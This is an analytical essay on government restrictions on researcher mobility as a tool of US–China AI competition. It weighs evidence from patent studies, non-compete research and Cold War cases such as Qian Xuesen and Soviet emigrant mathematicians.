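# Researcher mobility restrictions as a tool of AI competition, and their costs

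## What are researcher mobility restrictions, and what are they meant to achieve?

A researcher mobility restriction is any government measure that limits where researchers may study, work or travel, or that makes moving or staying risky for them. Governments have long placed such limits on people who hold military secrets. Starting in 2018, the United States extended them further into its universities, aiming mainly at Chinese students and scientists. In 2026, China extended them to staff at private companies that develop AI.

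Governments bar foreign students to deny a rival training and access to laboratories, and they restrict their own researchers' travel to retain their skills and stop them from revealing what they know. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, Chinese officials reportedly also worry that the United States might detain an AI expert and use that person as leverage in negotiations. The American and Chinese governments both cite national security, and both also have a technological lead in mind. In 2020 the White House defended a visa ban on some Chinese graduate students as part of keeping the country "militarily and technologically dominant".

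### Four kinds of measure

The ban in Proclamation 10043 is an entry restriction, a rule that keeps foreign students or researchers out by refusing visas, charging a fee or setting a quota. It applies to graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian science to serve the armed forces.

An exit control stops a country's own researchers from leaving, or makes them ask permission. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, included one in a regulation issued in July 2026. Article 4 (in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026) lets the commerce ministry and other departments forbid a citizen to leave who has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on how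 long this ban can last, whereas bans for its other offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, last between six months and three years. Most travellers will notice little change, because the regulation adds no general duty to seek approval before a trip, as the lawyers 宋 and 管 note in *841 号令深度解读* (2026). Leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly now need approval to travel, but this is a separate practice, known from anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

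A government can also leave researchers where they are and limit what they may work on, or for whom. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Chinese rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders when the technology involved is banned from export. An engineer could presumably break these rules on a video call without leaving China. Under the American "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a laboratory may need a licence before a foreign colleague can join a project.

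Investigations can change what researchers do without forbidding anything. The best-known case is the China Initiative, the US Justice Department's 2018 to 2022 programme against economic espionage linked to China, which investigated many academics. Such programmes raise concerns about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear suspicion or punishment. For example, a chemist might drop a legal joint paper with a laboratory in Shanghai even though nobody ordered it. The effect is hard to measure because a paper that was never written leaves no record.

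Vague rules can deter travel in the same way. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies its new exit rules only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Until then, an engineer who cannot tell whether a conference talk counts as a technology export has some reason to stay home.

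### Why AI is a likely case

Restricting people's movement can hold back a rival country only in a field where a few people matter a great deal, and AI looks like one. Writing for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) found 356 names on the seven main papers of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Only 31 of those names appear on all seven papers. Authorship does not prove that those 31 people are irreplaceable, but a government can keep track of 31 people individually, which it could not do with the workforce of a steel industry.

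Many leading AI researchers also come from China, including many who work in the United States. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining, all of them immigrants to the United States and seven from China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the field's most prestigious conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 27% had taken their first degree in China and 31% in the United States. By 2022 the Chinese share of top researchers at American organisations had reached 38%, according to figures from the Paulson Institute, a think tank, in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Where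 researchers took their first degree is only a rough guide to where they come from, but the error is unlikely to change the overall pattern.

Researchers matter because they carry tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. A published paper describes the method that succeeded, but rarely the twenty settings that failed, the early signs that a month-long training run is going wrong, or the order in which an experienced engineer would check for the cause. *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025), an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, makes the same point without using the term. It places the real value of research partnerships "behind the scenes", in raw data, shared laboratories, repeated experiments and early sight of new capabilities.

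Much AI knowledge, however, spreads without anyone travelling. Companies publish papers, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models. A mobility restriction can therefore hold back only the knowledge that moves with people, and how much that is remains an empirical question.

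### The relative-loss test

Mobility restrictions hurt both the country that imposes them and its rival. A country loses the work foreign students would have done in its laboratories if it turns them away, and what its engineers would have learned abroad if it keeps them at home. A restriction improves a country's relative position only if the rival loses proportionally more. Evidence of harm to just one side is therefore not enough to show whether a restriction worked.

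In a hypothetical case, country A produces 100 units of AI research a year and country B produces 80, so A's output is 1.25 times B's. A then bars researchers from B, which hurts both countries.

| | A's output | B's output | A's lead (A ÷ B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| A loses 5%, B loses 20% | 95 | 64 | 1.48 |
| A loses 10%, B loses 5% | 90 | 76 | 1.18 |

Both countries do worse in either case, but A's lead grows when B loses 20% and shrinks when B loses only 5%. The losses have to be compared as shares because B starts from a smaller total. If A lost 10 units and B only 9, A's lead would still rise to 1.27, since 9 is a larger share of 80 than 10 is of 100. In general, if A loses a fraction *a* of its output and B loses a fraction *b*, the restriction multiplies A's lead by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*), so the lead grows exactly when *b* is larger than *a*.

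A restriction may not weaken the rival at all. If A's visa rules send researchers home to B, they move from A's total to B's, and with A at 98 and B at 82, A's lead falls to a ratio of 1.20. The effect on the rival should be measured against what would have happened without the restriction, because Chinese research can grow by a tenth in a year and still be behind where it would otherwise have been. The ratio also leaves out other countries. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, observes that Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have widened their routes for foreign researchers, so A and B could both lose ground to a third country.

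Simon makes such a relative-loss claim, arguing that limits on Chinese students may weaken China but risk weakening the United States more. His reasons are that American research relies on foreign students for much of its labour, and that China responds to exclusion by building up its own training. His figures mostly concern the American research base, meaning the people, laboratories and funding that produce a country's research. For instance, 83% of the Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. This is good evidence of what the United States stands to lose, but it does not measure China's loss, so his claim about which side would lose more remains a judgement.

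Either loss is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose that scientists with Chinese co-authors published ten papers a year before a wave of investigations and nine a year afterwards, while similar scientists without Chinese co-authors went from ten to twelve. Without the investigations, the first group would presumably have reached twelve as well, so the loss is three papers a year, rather than the one suggested by comparing their output before and after.

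This method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel had the investigations never happened. Researchers can't check this directly. They can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't guarantee it. The China Initiative years call for particular care because the United States barred foreign nationals who had recently been in China in February 2020, and China restricted arrivals a month later. Those closures would have hurt scientists with Chinese co-authors even without any investigations. The comparison can also overstate the damage if scientists without Chinese ties win the grants that their colleagues lose, because their gain widens the gap between the groups.

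### Three positions

Some members of the US Congress want broad restrictions. In March 2025 Riley Moore, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced a bill to end all student visas for Chinese nationals. In *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (Office of Rep. Riley Moore, 2025), he argues that the visa programme in effect invites them to spy on the military and steal intellectual property. Senator Ashley Moody justifies treating every student alike by saying that Chinese law forces citizens to gather intelligence and that those who refuse face retaliation against themselves and their families. If she is right, screening individuals can never be enough, because a student with a clean record may come under pressure later.

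The announcement offers limited evidence for its argument. Of the three cases it lists, two involve pictures of military sites and only one involves the theft of technology. The ban would also cover people far from any sensitive field. Simon's breakdown adds up to about 266,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2024–25, including about 63,000 in mathematics or computer science and 15,000 in fine and applied arts. AIP's *Riley Moore*, a page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction in the House.

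China's security agencies apply a similar premise to the country's own citizens. *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (Global Times, 2024) reports a warning from the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, that foreign spies look for chances to intimidate travelling Chinese scholars into stealing secrets. Cai's *China's former state employees warned not to leak classified information* reports that the ministry has also called the management of former state employees who know such secrets "not a private affair". Both warnings concern state secrets, and applying the same reasoning to engineers at a private software company would extend it considerably.

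Others would rather recruit and retain researchers than restrict them, and argue that a country wins by being the place where researchers want to work. Sheehan and Zhuang, who take this view, found that of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in their sample who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They recommend research grants, more certainty about visas and better schooling at home. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), a scholars' association, opposed Moore's bill because it said the bill would harm the supply of talent. Some of the evidence for this view comes from economists such as William Kerr and William Lincoln, who have studied skilled-worker visas and invention. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, took a similar view of China's efforts to keep talent, saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" (quoted in Nusca,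 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

Johnston and Zegart also want the United States to compete for researchers, though their data are less encouraging. Thirteen of DeepSeek's contributors had spent five or more years in the United States. Most of them returned to China, and the length of their stay did not predict who would. This conflicts less than it seems to with the figure of 87 in 100, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in America, while Johnston and Zegart started from the author list of a Chinese company, which leaves out most of those who never returned.

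Simon proposes narrow restrictions under the name "smart openness". Education and fundamental research would stay open by default, with safeguards for listed fields such as advanced chipmaking and military uses of AI, and officials would consider a project's risk before the researcher's nationality. The House committee's position falls between Simon's and Moore's. It acknowledges that foreign students strengthen American innovation but calls for stricter visa screening, mandatory reporting and limits on what Chinese nationals may do while they live in the country. Its report documents many ties between students and Chinese military universities, but WFYI (2025), an Indiana public broadcaster, pointed out that it documents no confirmed case of academic espionage at the six universities it examined.

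Simon and the House Select Committee on the CCP agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. The committee found that federal grants were paying 402 Chinese graduate students at one university. It objects that taxpayers are funding the training of a rival's engineers in posts that Americans could have filled. Simon argues that such students keep American laboratories running and that most of them stay after graduation. The two disagree more sharply over whether sensitive work can be separated and protected. Simon thinks that clear and regularly updated lists can do this. The committee replies that the label "fundamental research" shows only that researchers intend to publish, and that Chinese weapons programmes have already drawn on American work with that label.

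## How much knowledge moves when a researcher moves?

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen took his know-how with him when he left the United States for China in 1955, and he later led work on Chinese missiles. One case cannot show how often this happens or how much the receiving country gains. Economists have tried to measure both, mostly by counting patents.

### What a departing researcher takes

Suppose an engineer has spent three years helping to train a company's largest AI models and then joins a competitor abroad. She takes no files, but she knows which methods work, including the team's methods for filtering data and choosing the order in which the model sees it. Her new colleagues may have read about these methods, but a paper often describes a dozen changes together, and she knows which two produced most of the improvement.

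A researcher's knowledge of what failed may be especially valuable to her new team. Suppose there are twenty plausible ways to set up a training run, only four work well, and each takes a week to test. A team starting from nothing may need all twenty weeks. If she remembers which sixteen failed, the team needs only four weeks and uses less computing time. Papers usually leave out failed attempts because conferences reward successful results and companies gain nothing by helping competitors avoid the same failures.

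She also has judgement about what to try. After years of watching training runs go wrong, she can tell which odd result is probably a bug and which deserves another month of work. She could not write all of this down, and she will apply it to problems that neither company has met yet. Finally, she knows people, so she can call a former colleague with a question, tell her new employer whom to recruit, and perhaps persuade two or three friends to follow her.

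A list of training settings that failed loses much of its value once the field moves to new chips or a new model design, while a researcher's judgement and contacts stay useful for years. Delaying her move by a year would therefore do much more to protect a training recipe than to keep her judgement and contacts from a rival.

Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that a firm can easily find out where a former employee works, but can rarely tell whether she is keeping a non-disclosure agreement. Governments face the same problem, since a border officer can check a scientist's passport but nobody can check what she says in a laboratory abroad. But restricting people's movement also restricts the use of everything they know. Marx and Fleming quote a speech-recognition specialist with a doctorate and twenty years in the field whose contract stopped her from using any of her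 knowledge at a competitor, although she estimated that her last employer had added perhaps 2% to it.

### The chemists who fled Nazi Germany

The best evidence that people carry knowledge across borders comes from the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, that the Nazi government ordered in April 1933. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) lists 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three of them lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The paper studies chemists because they patent much of what they invent, whereas the émigré physicists who built the atomic bomb worked in secret.

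"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" treats the American patent office's technology classes as research fields. It compares 60 fields in which at least one émigré chemist held a patent with 106 in which other German chemists held patents but no émigré did. It counts the patents of American inventors between 1920 and 1970, excluding the émigrés' own. In the émigré fields, the yearly average rose from 149 patents per field before 1933 to 287 afterwards, a gain of 138. In the other fields it rose from 218 to 249, a gain of about 30. The difference-in-differences is therefore about 108 patents per field per year. After controlling for the age of each field, foreign patenting and agreements among firms to pool patents, the estimated gain is 75, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields.

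To address the possibility that the émigrés simply went into fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the patents that dismissed chemists had taken out before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. The estimated gain rose to 71%. One explanation is that anti-Semitic employers had kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields, which would have lowered the simpler estimate. The result was somewhat weaker when they let each field continue its own earlier trend, as many of the yearly estimates lost statistical significance. The gain still looks solid, but its size is uncertain.

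Inventor records help explain how the knowledge spread. The growth came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, while Americans who had already patented there did not become more productive. About 58 extra inventors entered each émigré field every year, equal to 35% of the comparison average, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents between them in these fields before 1933 and 568 afterwards, but many were probably just starting their careers, so the raw increase exaggerates the émigrés' influence. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after the first dismissals.

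Germany's losses followed a similar pattern. In earlier work that the three authors summarise, Waldinger found that professors who kept their posts published about as much as before. But the departments that had lost scientists declined for a long time, mainly because they hired weaker replacements, and their doctoral students did worse. This suggests that a returning AI scientist may have most of her effect through the people she trains, which a count of her own papers after five years would miss.

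Advocates of restriction can fairly cite this history to show what a rival stands to gain from a few dozen people. It also counts against entry restrictions, because the country that gained had let the chemists in. Host countries don't always gain so clearly. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran of the Soviet mathematicians who later emigrated to the United States. It found that American mathematicians in the same specialities published less after the émigrés arrived, possibly because the two groups were competing for the same journal space.

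### When firms stop people from leaving

Non-compete clauses let economists study what happens when job moves are blocked. Employees who sign one promise not to join a competitor for a set period after leaving, usually one or two years. Each American state decides whether its courts will enforce these clauses. Michigan banned them in 1905, but in 1985 its legislature unintentionally repealed the ban along with a batch of old antitrust laws.

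Because Michigan's repeal of its ban on enforcing noncompete clauses was unplanned, it came close to an experiment. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that never enforced the clauses. They recorded a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. This misses anyone who moved and never patented again, but it does so in every state. Marx and Fleming report that job changes among Michigan inventors fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The fall was largest among highly specialised inventors. A general programmer can find work in another industry, but a speech-recognition scientist may have only a handful of possible employers, all of them competitors. People who know how to train the largest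 AI models are in a similar position.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied every change in state law on enforcing noncompete clauses between 1991 and 2014. An average tightening cut a state's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by 16 to 18%, and the loss lasted at least ten years. Patents fell even though listed companies raised their research spending relative to their assets by about 10% when enforcement became stricter. That increase supports employers' argument that firms spend more on research when staff cannot take the results to a competitor.

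Johnson and colleagues checked whether patents fell because companies were keeping more inventions secret. Companies' annual filings showed almost no change in the use of trade secrets. Patents also fell sharply in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything, though that result is less certain. Their most informative finding is that patents building on another American company's work fell twice as much as other patents, as one would expect if engineers had been carrying ideas from firm to firm.

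Reinmuth and Rockall, two economists at Stanford, tracked the law changes differently in *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (2024) and found a similar fall in patenting, 13% for an average tightening. They found the effect mainly among incumbents, while Johnson and his co-authors found it largest among start-ups.

These results support the view that people carry valuable knowledge, but they also suggest that blocking them can leave everyone with less of it. A government might accept that loss if its rival lost more. The non-compete studies combine the effects on firms that lose an engineer and firms that gain one, whereas a country competing with China cares which side gets the engineer. A strict state law blocks hiring as well as departures, while a country with exit controls can still recruit abroad. So the 16 to 18% loss is not an estimate of the loss an exit control would cause.

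The inventors' own reactions are a better guide. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that some left Michigan. They measured the share of patents showing that an inventor had changed employer and moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, this share rose from 0.24% to 0.32% in Michigan and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states, so it doubled relative to those states. The relative rise was 187% among inventors whose patents attracted more citations than the median, and 46% among the rest. These figures are rough, since the matched sample contains only about fifty such moves. Still, the people with the best offers elsewhere seem to have been the most likely to leave, and they are presumably the ones a government would most want to keep. Unlike a state, a national government can stop people from crossing its border, but exit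 controls do nothing to attract those who are already abroad.

People also obeyed non-compete clauses that nobody enforced. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, often for lower pay, though none of them had been sued. Others stayed in the field but hid from former colleagues, and one company kept new recruits out of its telephone directory so that their old employer could not find them.

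### Scientists who train in America and leave

The question closest to current policy is what the United States loses when a foreign student earns a doctorate there and goes home. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with records of about 800,000 science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded between 1980 and 2019. The study used a machine-learning model to match graduates to their later papers, and took each person's location from the employer listed on those papers. It counted a graduate as having left once papers with a foreign address outnumbered papers with an American one for two consecutive years. When checked against careers that researchers had listed themselves in a public registry, the method found about 80% of real moves, and about 85% of the moves it flagged were real.

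About 10% of graduates had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after fifteen. Among those with AI-related dissertations, between 20% and 30% had left after fifteen years, compared with almost a third in quantum science and less than 20% in biotechnology. The overall rates have been fairly stable for decades. People who stayed had slightly stronger early records, with about 10% more patent citations per paper.

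The sample includes only graduates with at least five papers, because the method needs several addresses to detect a move. It cannot track an AI graduate who joins a company and stops publishing. The fifteen-year figures for AI describe people who graduated between 2000 and 2009, well before the present boom, so they are a weak guide to what a student finishing in 2026 will do.

China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s, but it still takes a small share of the total. Among the graduates of 2015 to 2019, about half of those who left within five years went to Asia, and about 40% of that half went to China. Out of every 100 research-active graduates, more than 40 were foreign nationals, roughly ten left within five years, and about two went to China. Even so few departures can matter, since 26 chemists were enough to change American invention. The effect depends largely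 on which researchers leave, which these averages don't show.

Shvadron and colleagues then asked who uses the work of the people who leave. For every patent in their data that cited a leaver's papers, they recorded the owner's country. American owners made 70% of the citations to papers from before the move and 50% of those to papers from after it. The destination country's share rose from 2% to 10%, and third countries gained the other 12 percentage points.

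| Owners of the citing patents | Papers from before the move | Papers from after the move |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 50% |
| Destination country | 2% | 10% |
| All other countries | 28% | 40% |

Both sides of the debate can use these numbers. The destination's share of citations grows fivefold, which is a real transfer. But American owners still make five times as many citations as owners in the destination country, and their remaining 50% share is about the same as their share of citations to foreign science generally. If the United States had refused the student entry and she had done similar work abroad, American owners would probably have made about half the citations to all of it, including the early papers. By admitting her, the United States got the larger share for as long as she stayed, though the training may also have made her later work more useful to her home country.

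A patent citation shows that an inventor, lawyer or patent examiner thought a paper relevant to an invention, but it does not prove that anyone learned from the paper, because applicants cite earlier work partly to satisfy the law. Shvadron and his co-authors got similar results when they counted only citations in the body of the patent, which better reflect real use. American law requires applicants to disclose relevant work they know about, which probably inflates the American share both before and after a move. The 20-point fall is therefore more trustworthy than the levels of 70% and 50%.

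Citations miss much of what worries governments. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and weapons laboratories have little reason to file public patents. Citations also point only to published papers, so they don't record the failed experiments that a scientist describes to her new team. The destination shares are averages over many countries and fields, so China's gain in AI could be much larger or smaller. Even so, the 20-point fall concerns papers that anyone could read. If people use published work more when its author lives nearby, proximity probably matters even more for unpublished know-how.

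### Routes that need no traveller

AI know-how can spread without anyone changing jobs, through papers, open-weight models, distillation and spying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how its makers built it. Spies can steal code, documents or the model itself, sometimes over a network and sometimes through an employee who never leaves the country.

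| Route | What the recipient gets | What is usually missing | Can limits on movement stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher moves | Working methods, failures, judgement, contacts | Work the person was not part of | Largely, for that person |
| Published papers | Methods that worked, test results | Failures and details the company withholds | No |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Training data and the reasons for each choice | No |
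| Copying a model's outputs | Some of the stronger model's abilities | The means of building a better one | No |
| Espionage | Code, documents, possibly the model | The experience needed to use them well | Only where the spy has to travel |

In 2026, a competent team can learn enough from public sources to build a good model. DeepSeek became one of the leading AI developers even though few of its contributors had spent many years in the United States.

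Companies nevertheless act as if much of this knowledge stays in people's heads. They can all read the same papers, yet they compete fiercely for individual researchers, as Meta did for its Superintelligence Lab. Their offers are imperfect evidence, because an employer pays for talent as well as for what someone learned in the last job. Tacit knowledge probably now matters more for building next year's models, which no paper yet describes, than for matching last year's. If so, blocking a move gains at most the time it takes others to publish, copy or rediscover what the researcher knows. Nobody has measured that time for AI. It may be only months for a training method but years for the judgement needed to lead a laboratory.

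The share of knowledge that is tacit may also be shrinking. AI agents that run experiments can log every failed attempt, recording knowledge that once existed only in an engineer's memory. A company could then lose less when an engineer leaves and more when someone copies its records, which a travel ban does not prevent.

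## What did Cold War restrictions on scientists achieve?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped scientists from travelling, mainly to keep military technology from the other side. Historians and economists can document what those scientists went on to do, but they can only guess what the scientists would have done if nobody had stopped them. People who disagree about these cases usually disagree about that guess.

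### The American ban on returning to China

About 5,000 Chinese students and scientists were in the United States when the Communists took power in China in 1949, according to *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang, 2010). Earlier generations had mostly gone home after their studies, partly because American law gave them little choice. Even after Congress repealed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1943, the quota for Chinese immigrants was only 105 a year.

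At first the American government wanted the Chinese students to go home. Howland Sargent, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told a conference in October 1949 that both countries would benefit if as many as possible returned, and the State Department saw them as a way to spread American influence in a Communist country. Hundreds left between late 1949 and the autumn of 1951. Deng Jiaxian earned his doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue University in 1950, returned to China the same year and became one of the main architects of its nuclear weapons.

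The Korean War, which began in June 1950, slowly reversed the policy. The immigration service regarded the students as potential troublemakers and wanted them gone, while the State Department offered them scholarships and permission to work so that they would stay. In September 1951 the government began stopping students from leaving. When a ship carrying 21 of them to China called at Honolulu, officials prevented nine from reboarding. A letter warned the nine that leaving could bring a fine of $5,000 or up to five years in prison. Many others who had applied to leave soon received similar letters, especially those in science, technology, agriculture and medicine.

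The government was guarding the students' training, since few of them knew any secrets. In August 1954 a group of them wrote to President Eisenhower that what they had learned "involved no codes of secrecy". Some American scholars of East Asia argued that the knowledge the students took home would harm the United States less than the ill will caused by holding them. That was also a guess, and it did not persuade the government. The government eventually let the students go because it wanted China to release American prisoners of war and civilians. By June 1955 the immigration service was arresting and deporting those who had not left quickly enough.

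About 4,000 of the 5,000 stayed for good, but the ban was not the only reason. Many had chosen to stay before it existed, including the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee, who won the Nobel Prize in 1957. Others wanted to leave in 1951 but changed their minds after finding jobs, which the government had made easier just as it banned departures. Wang gives no total for the people officials formally stopped, so nobody can say how many of the 4,000 stayed because of the ban and how many because of the jobs or the news from China. The ban came too late to affect Deng, and it delayed those determined to leave by about four years.

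The benefit to the United States of keeping most of this generation is easier to document. Steven Chu and Roger Tsien, American-born children of this generation, also won Nobel Prizes. After relations with China improved in the 1970s, scientists who had stayed worked with those who had returned to bring a new generation of Chinese students to American universities. Between 1983 and 2003 these students earned 35,321 doctorates in science and engineering, about a tenth of the American total, and about 90% of them stayed in the United States.

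The returnees mattered a great deal to China because it had so few trained scientists. Between 1949 and 1956, 129 of them joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and 109 reached the rank of associate research fellow, holding a quarter of the posts at that rank. In 1999 China gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, and nine of them had returned between 1949 and 1957. But China wasted some of this talent during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when many returnees were accused of being American agents and severely punished.

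### Did holding Qian Xuesen help or hurt?

Qian was a leading aerodynamics expert at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A year before the general ban, the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of belonging to the Communist Party. He then made plans to return to China. The government arrested him in the summer of 1950 and released him. It ordered his deportation but suspended the order and forbade him to leave. He sailed in September 1955. In China he directed the academy's Institute of Mechanics and organised the country's rocket and missile programmes.

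One can argue that keeping Qian in the United States for five years was worth it because his knowledge went stale. He had lost access to secret work in 1950, and American missile technology was moving fast. A false accusation against him lends some support to this argument. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing that wrongly said Qian had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile, and had taken its technology to China. A congressional committee on Chinese espionage accepted the claim. The space historian Dwayne Day later pointed out that the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. Qian therefore could not have passed on the Titan's secrets, and he had no first-hand knowledge of the missiles that America was then starting to build.

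China, however, needed the details of the latest American missile less than it needed someone who could plan a missile programme, choose its people and train them, and a scientist does not lose those skills in five years. Wang writes that the Chinese government decided to start its missile programme in large part because Qian had come back. In 1958 Qian also helped found the University of Science and Technology of China, reportedly on Caltech's model.

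Both arguments can be right. By holding him, the United States probably delayed China's start and certainly deprived it of up-to-date detail. But it is on record that he made plans to leave only after the government had driven him out of American defence research. It is a reasonable guess that he would have stayed for good if officials had left him his clearance, since most of his Chinese contemporaries did stay. If so, the government turned one of its best engineers into the head of a rival's missile programme, and the five-year delay made up for only part of the loss.

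How much China would have achieved without him is harder to judge. The Soviet Union gave it missiles and engineering help in the late 1950s, and most of the 23 scientists honoured in 1999 were not returnees of that period. China would probably have built long-range missiles anyway, but later.

Officials also had trouble deciding what they were looking for. In 1950 they detained the nuclear physicist Zhao Zhongyao in Japan for several months, until they were satisfied that his luggage held no classified documents. Zhao then took about $50,000 worth of particle accelerator parts, which the FBI had inspected, to China. They became the basis of some of the country's earliest research and teaching in high-energy physics.

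### The closed Soviet border

No Soviet citizen could leave the country without an exit visa. People who applied to emigrate, many of them Jewish, often lost their jobs, and officials refused many scientists on the grounds that they knew state secrets. These "refuseniks" could wait for years, shut out of laboratories, and some held scientific seminars in their flats. In 1972 the government began taxing emigrants with degrees to recover the cost of their education, though it stopped collecting the tax the next year under American pressure. Refusing scientists visas and shutting them out of laboratories kept them in the country, but the state lost most of the work they could have done.

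Soviet controls restricted the exchange of ideas as well as travel, even for scientists who never applied to emigrate. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* draws on the recollections of Boris Polyak, a mathematician who worked under these rules. Scientists needed permission to attend international conferences, and officials had to approve the full text of their talks. Censors opened letters in both directions. In the late 1940s the security police summoned and investigated a professor, Tsypkin, because an American reader had written to him about one of his papers. Even at the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States.

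It is difficult to say how much this isolation harmed Soviet science, because there was no open Soviet Union to compare it with, but its effect on what mathematicians studied is clear. Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers as Soviet mathematicians overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Some of these gaps had other causes, but isolation allowed them to last for decades. For example, Andrey Kolmogorov built a strong school of probability theory in Moscow, and the state spent little on fields that needed equipment, such as computer science.

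Despite their isolation, Soviet mathematicians did outstanding work in the fields they chose. Isolation may hurt mathematics less than any other science, because mathematicians need little equipment. Polyak remembers 1955 to 1970, when the rules were least oppressive, as a golden age and 1970 to 1985 as a period of decline. This fits the view that openness helps, but it is one man's memory, and much else in Soviet life declined in the later period. The boycott of German scientists after the First World War is easier to study because it cut off contacts suddenly.

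Soviet isolation also hurt American researchers. In 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a radiation belt. Soviet rockets had already found it in 1959, and an English translation of the Soviet report had appeared in 1960. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for twenty years until he asked a Soviet visitor, whose colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such questions.

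Citations suggest that many American mathematicians were in Diaconis's position. After 1990, the share of their citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share going to pre-1990 Soviet papers also rose, to 40% above its earlier trend, although English translations of many of them had been available for years. Americans seem to have used this work only when they could meet the people who understood it. This is some of the best evidence that the movement of people helps spread even published knowledge.

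### What happened when the mathematicians left

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its mathematicians could leave. Borjas and Doran estimate that 1,051 of about 12,200 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who went to the United States had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Exit controls had evidently kept many of the best mathematicians in the country. But the Russian economy was also collapsing, so some of those who left might have stayed if the economy had been stronger.

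Borjas and Doran used the uneven specialisation of Soviet mathematicians to measure how their arrival affected American mathematicians. An American who worked on integral equations had many new competitors and possible collaborators, while an American statistician had hardly any. For each of 29,392 American mathematicians, Borjas and Doran calculated how closely the person's fields before 1990 matched the Soviet pattern. They then compared how the output of people with high and low scores changed after 1992. This is a difference-in-differences design that uses degrees of exposure instead of two separate groups.

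Americans in the Soviet fields published less. The estimate implies that a mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, with a correlation of 1, published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. Actual losses were smaller because nobody near the top of the profession matched the pattern perfectly, and the highest correlation among the ten Americans with the most papers was 0.63. For the quarter of mathematicians with the closest match, the expected number of papers in the top tenth by citations for their year fell by about 20%.

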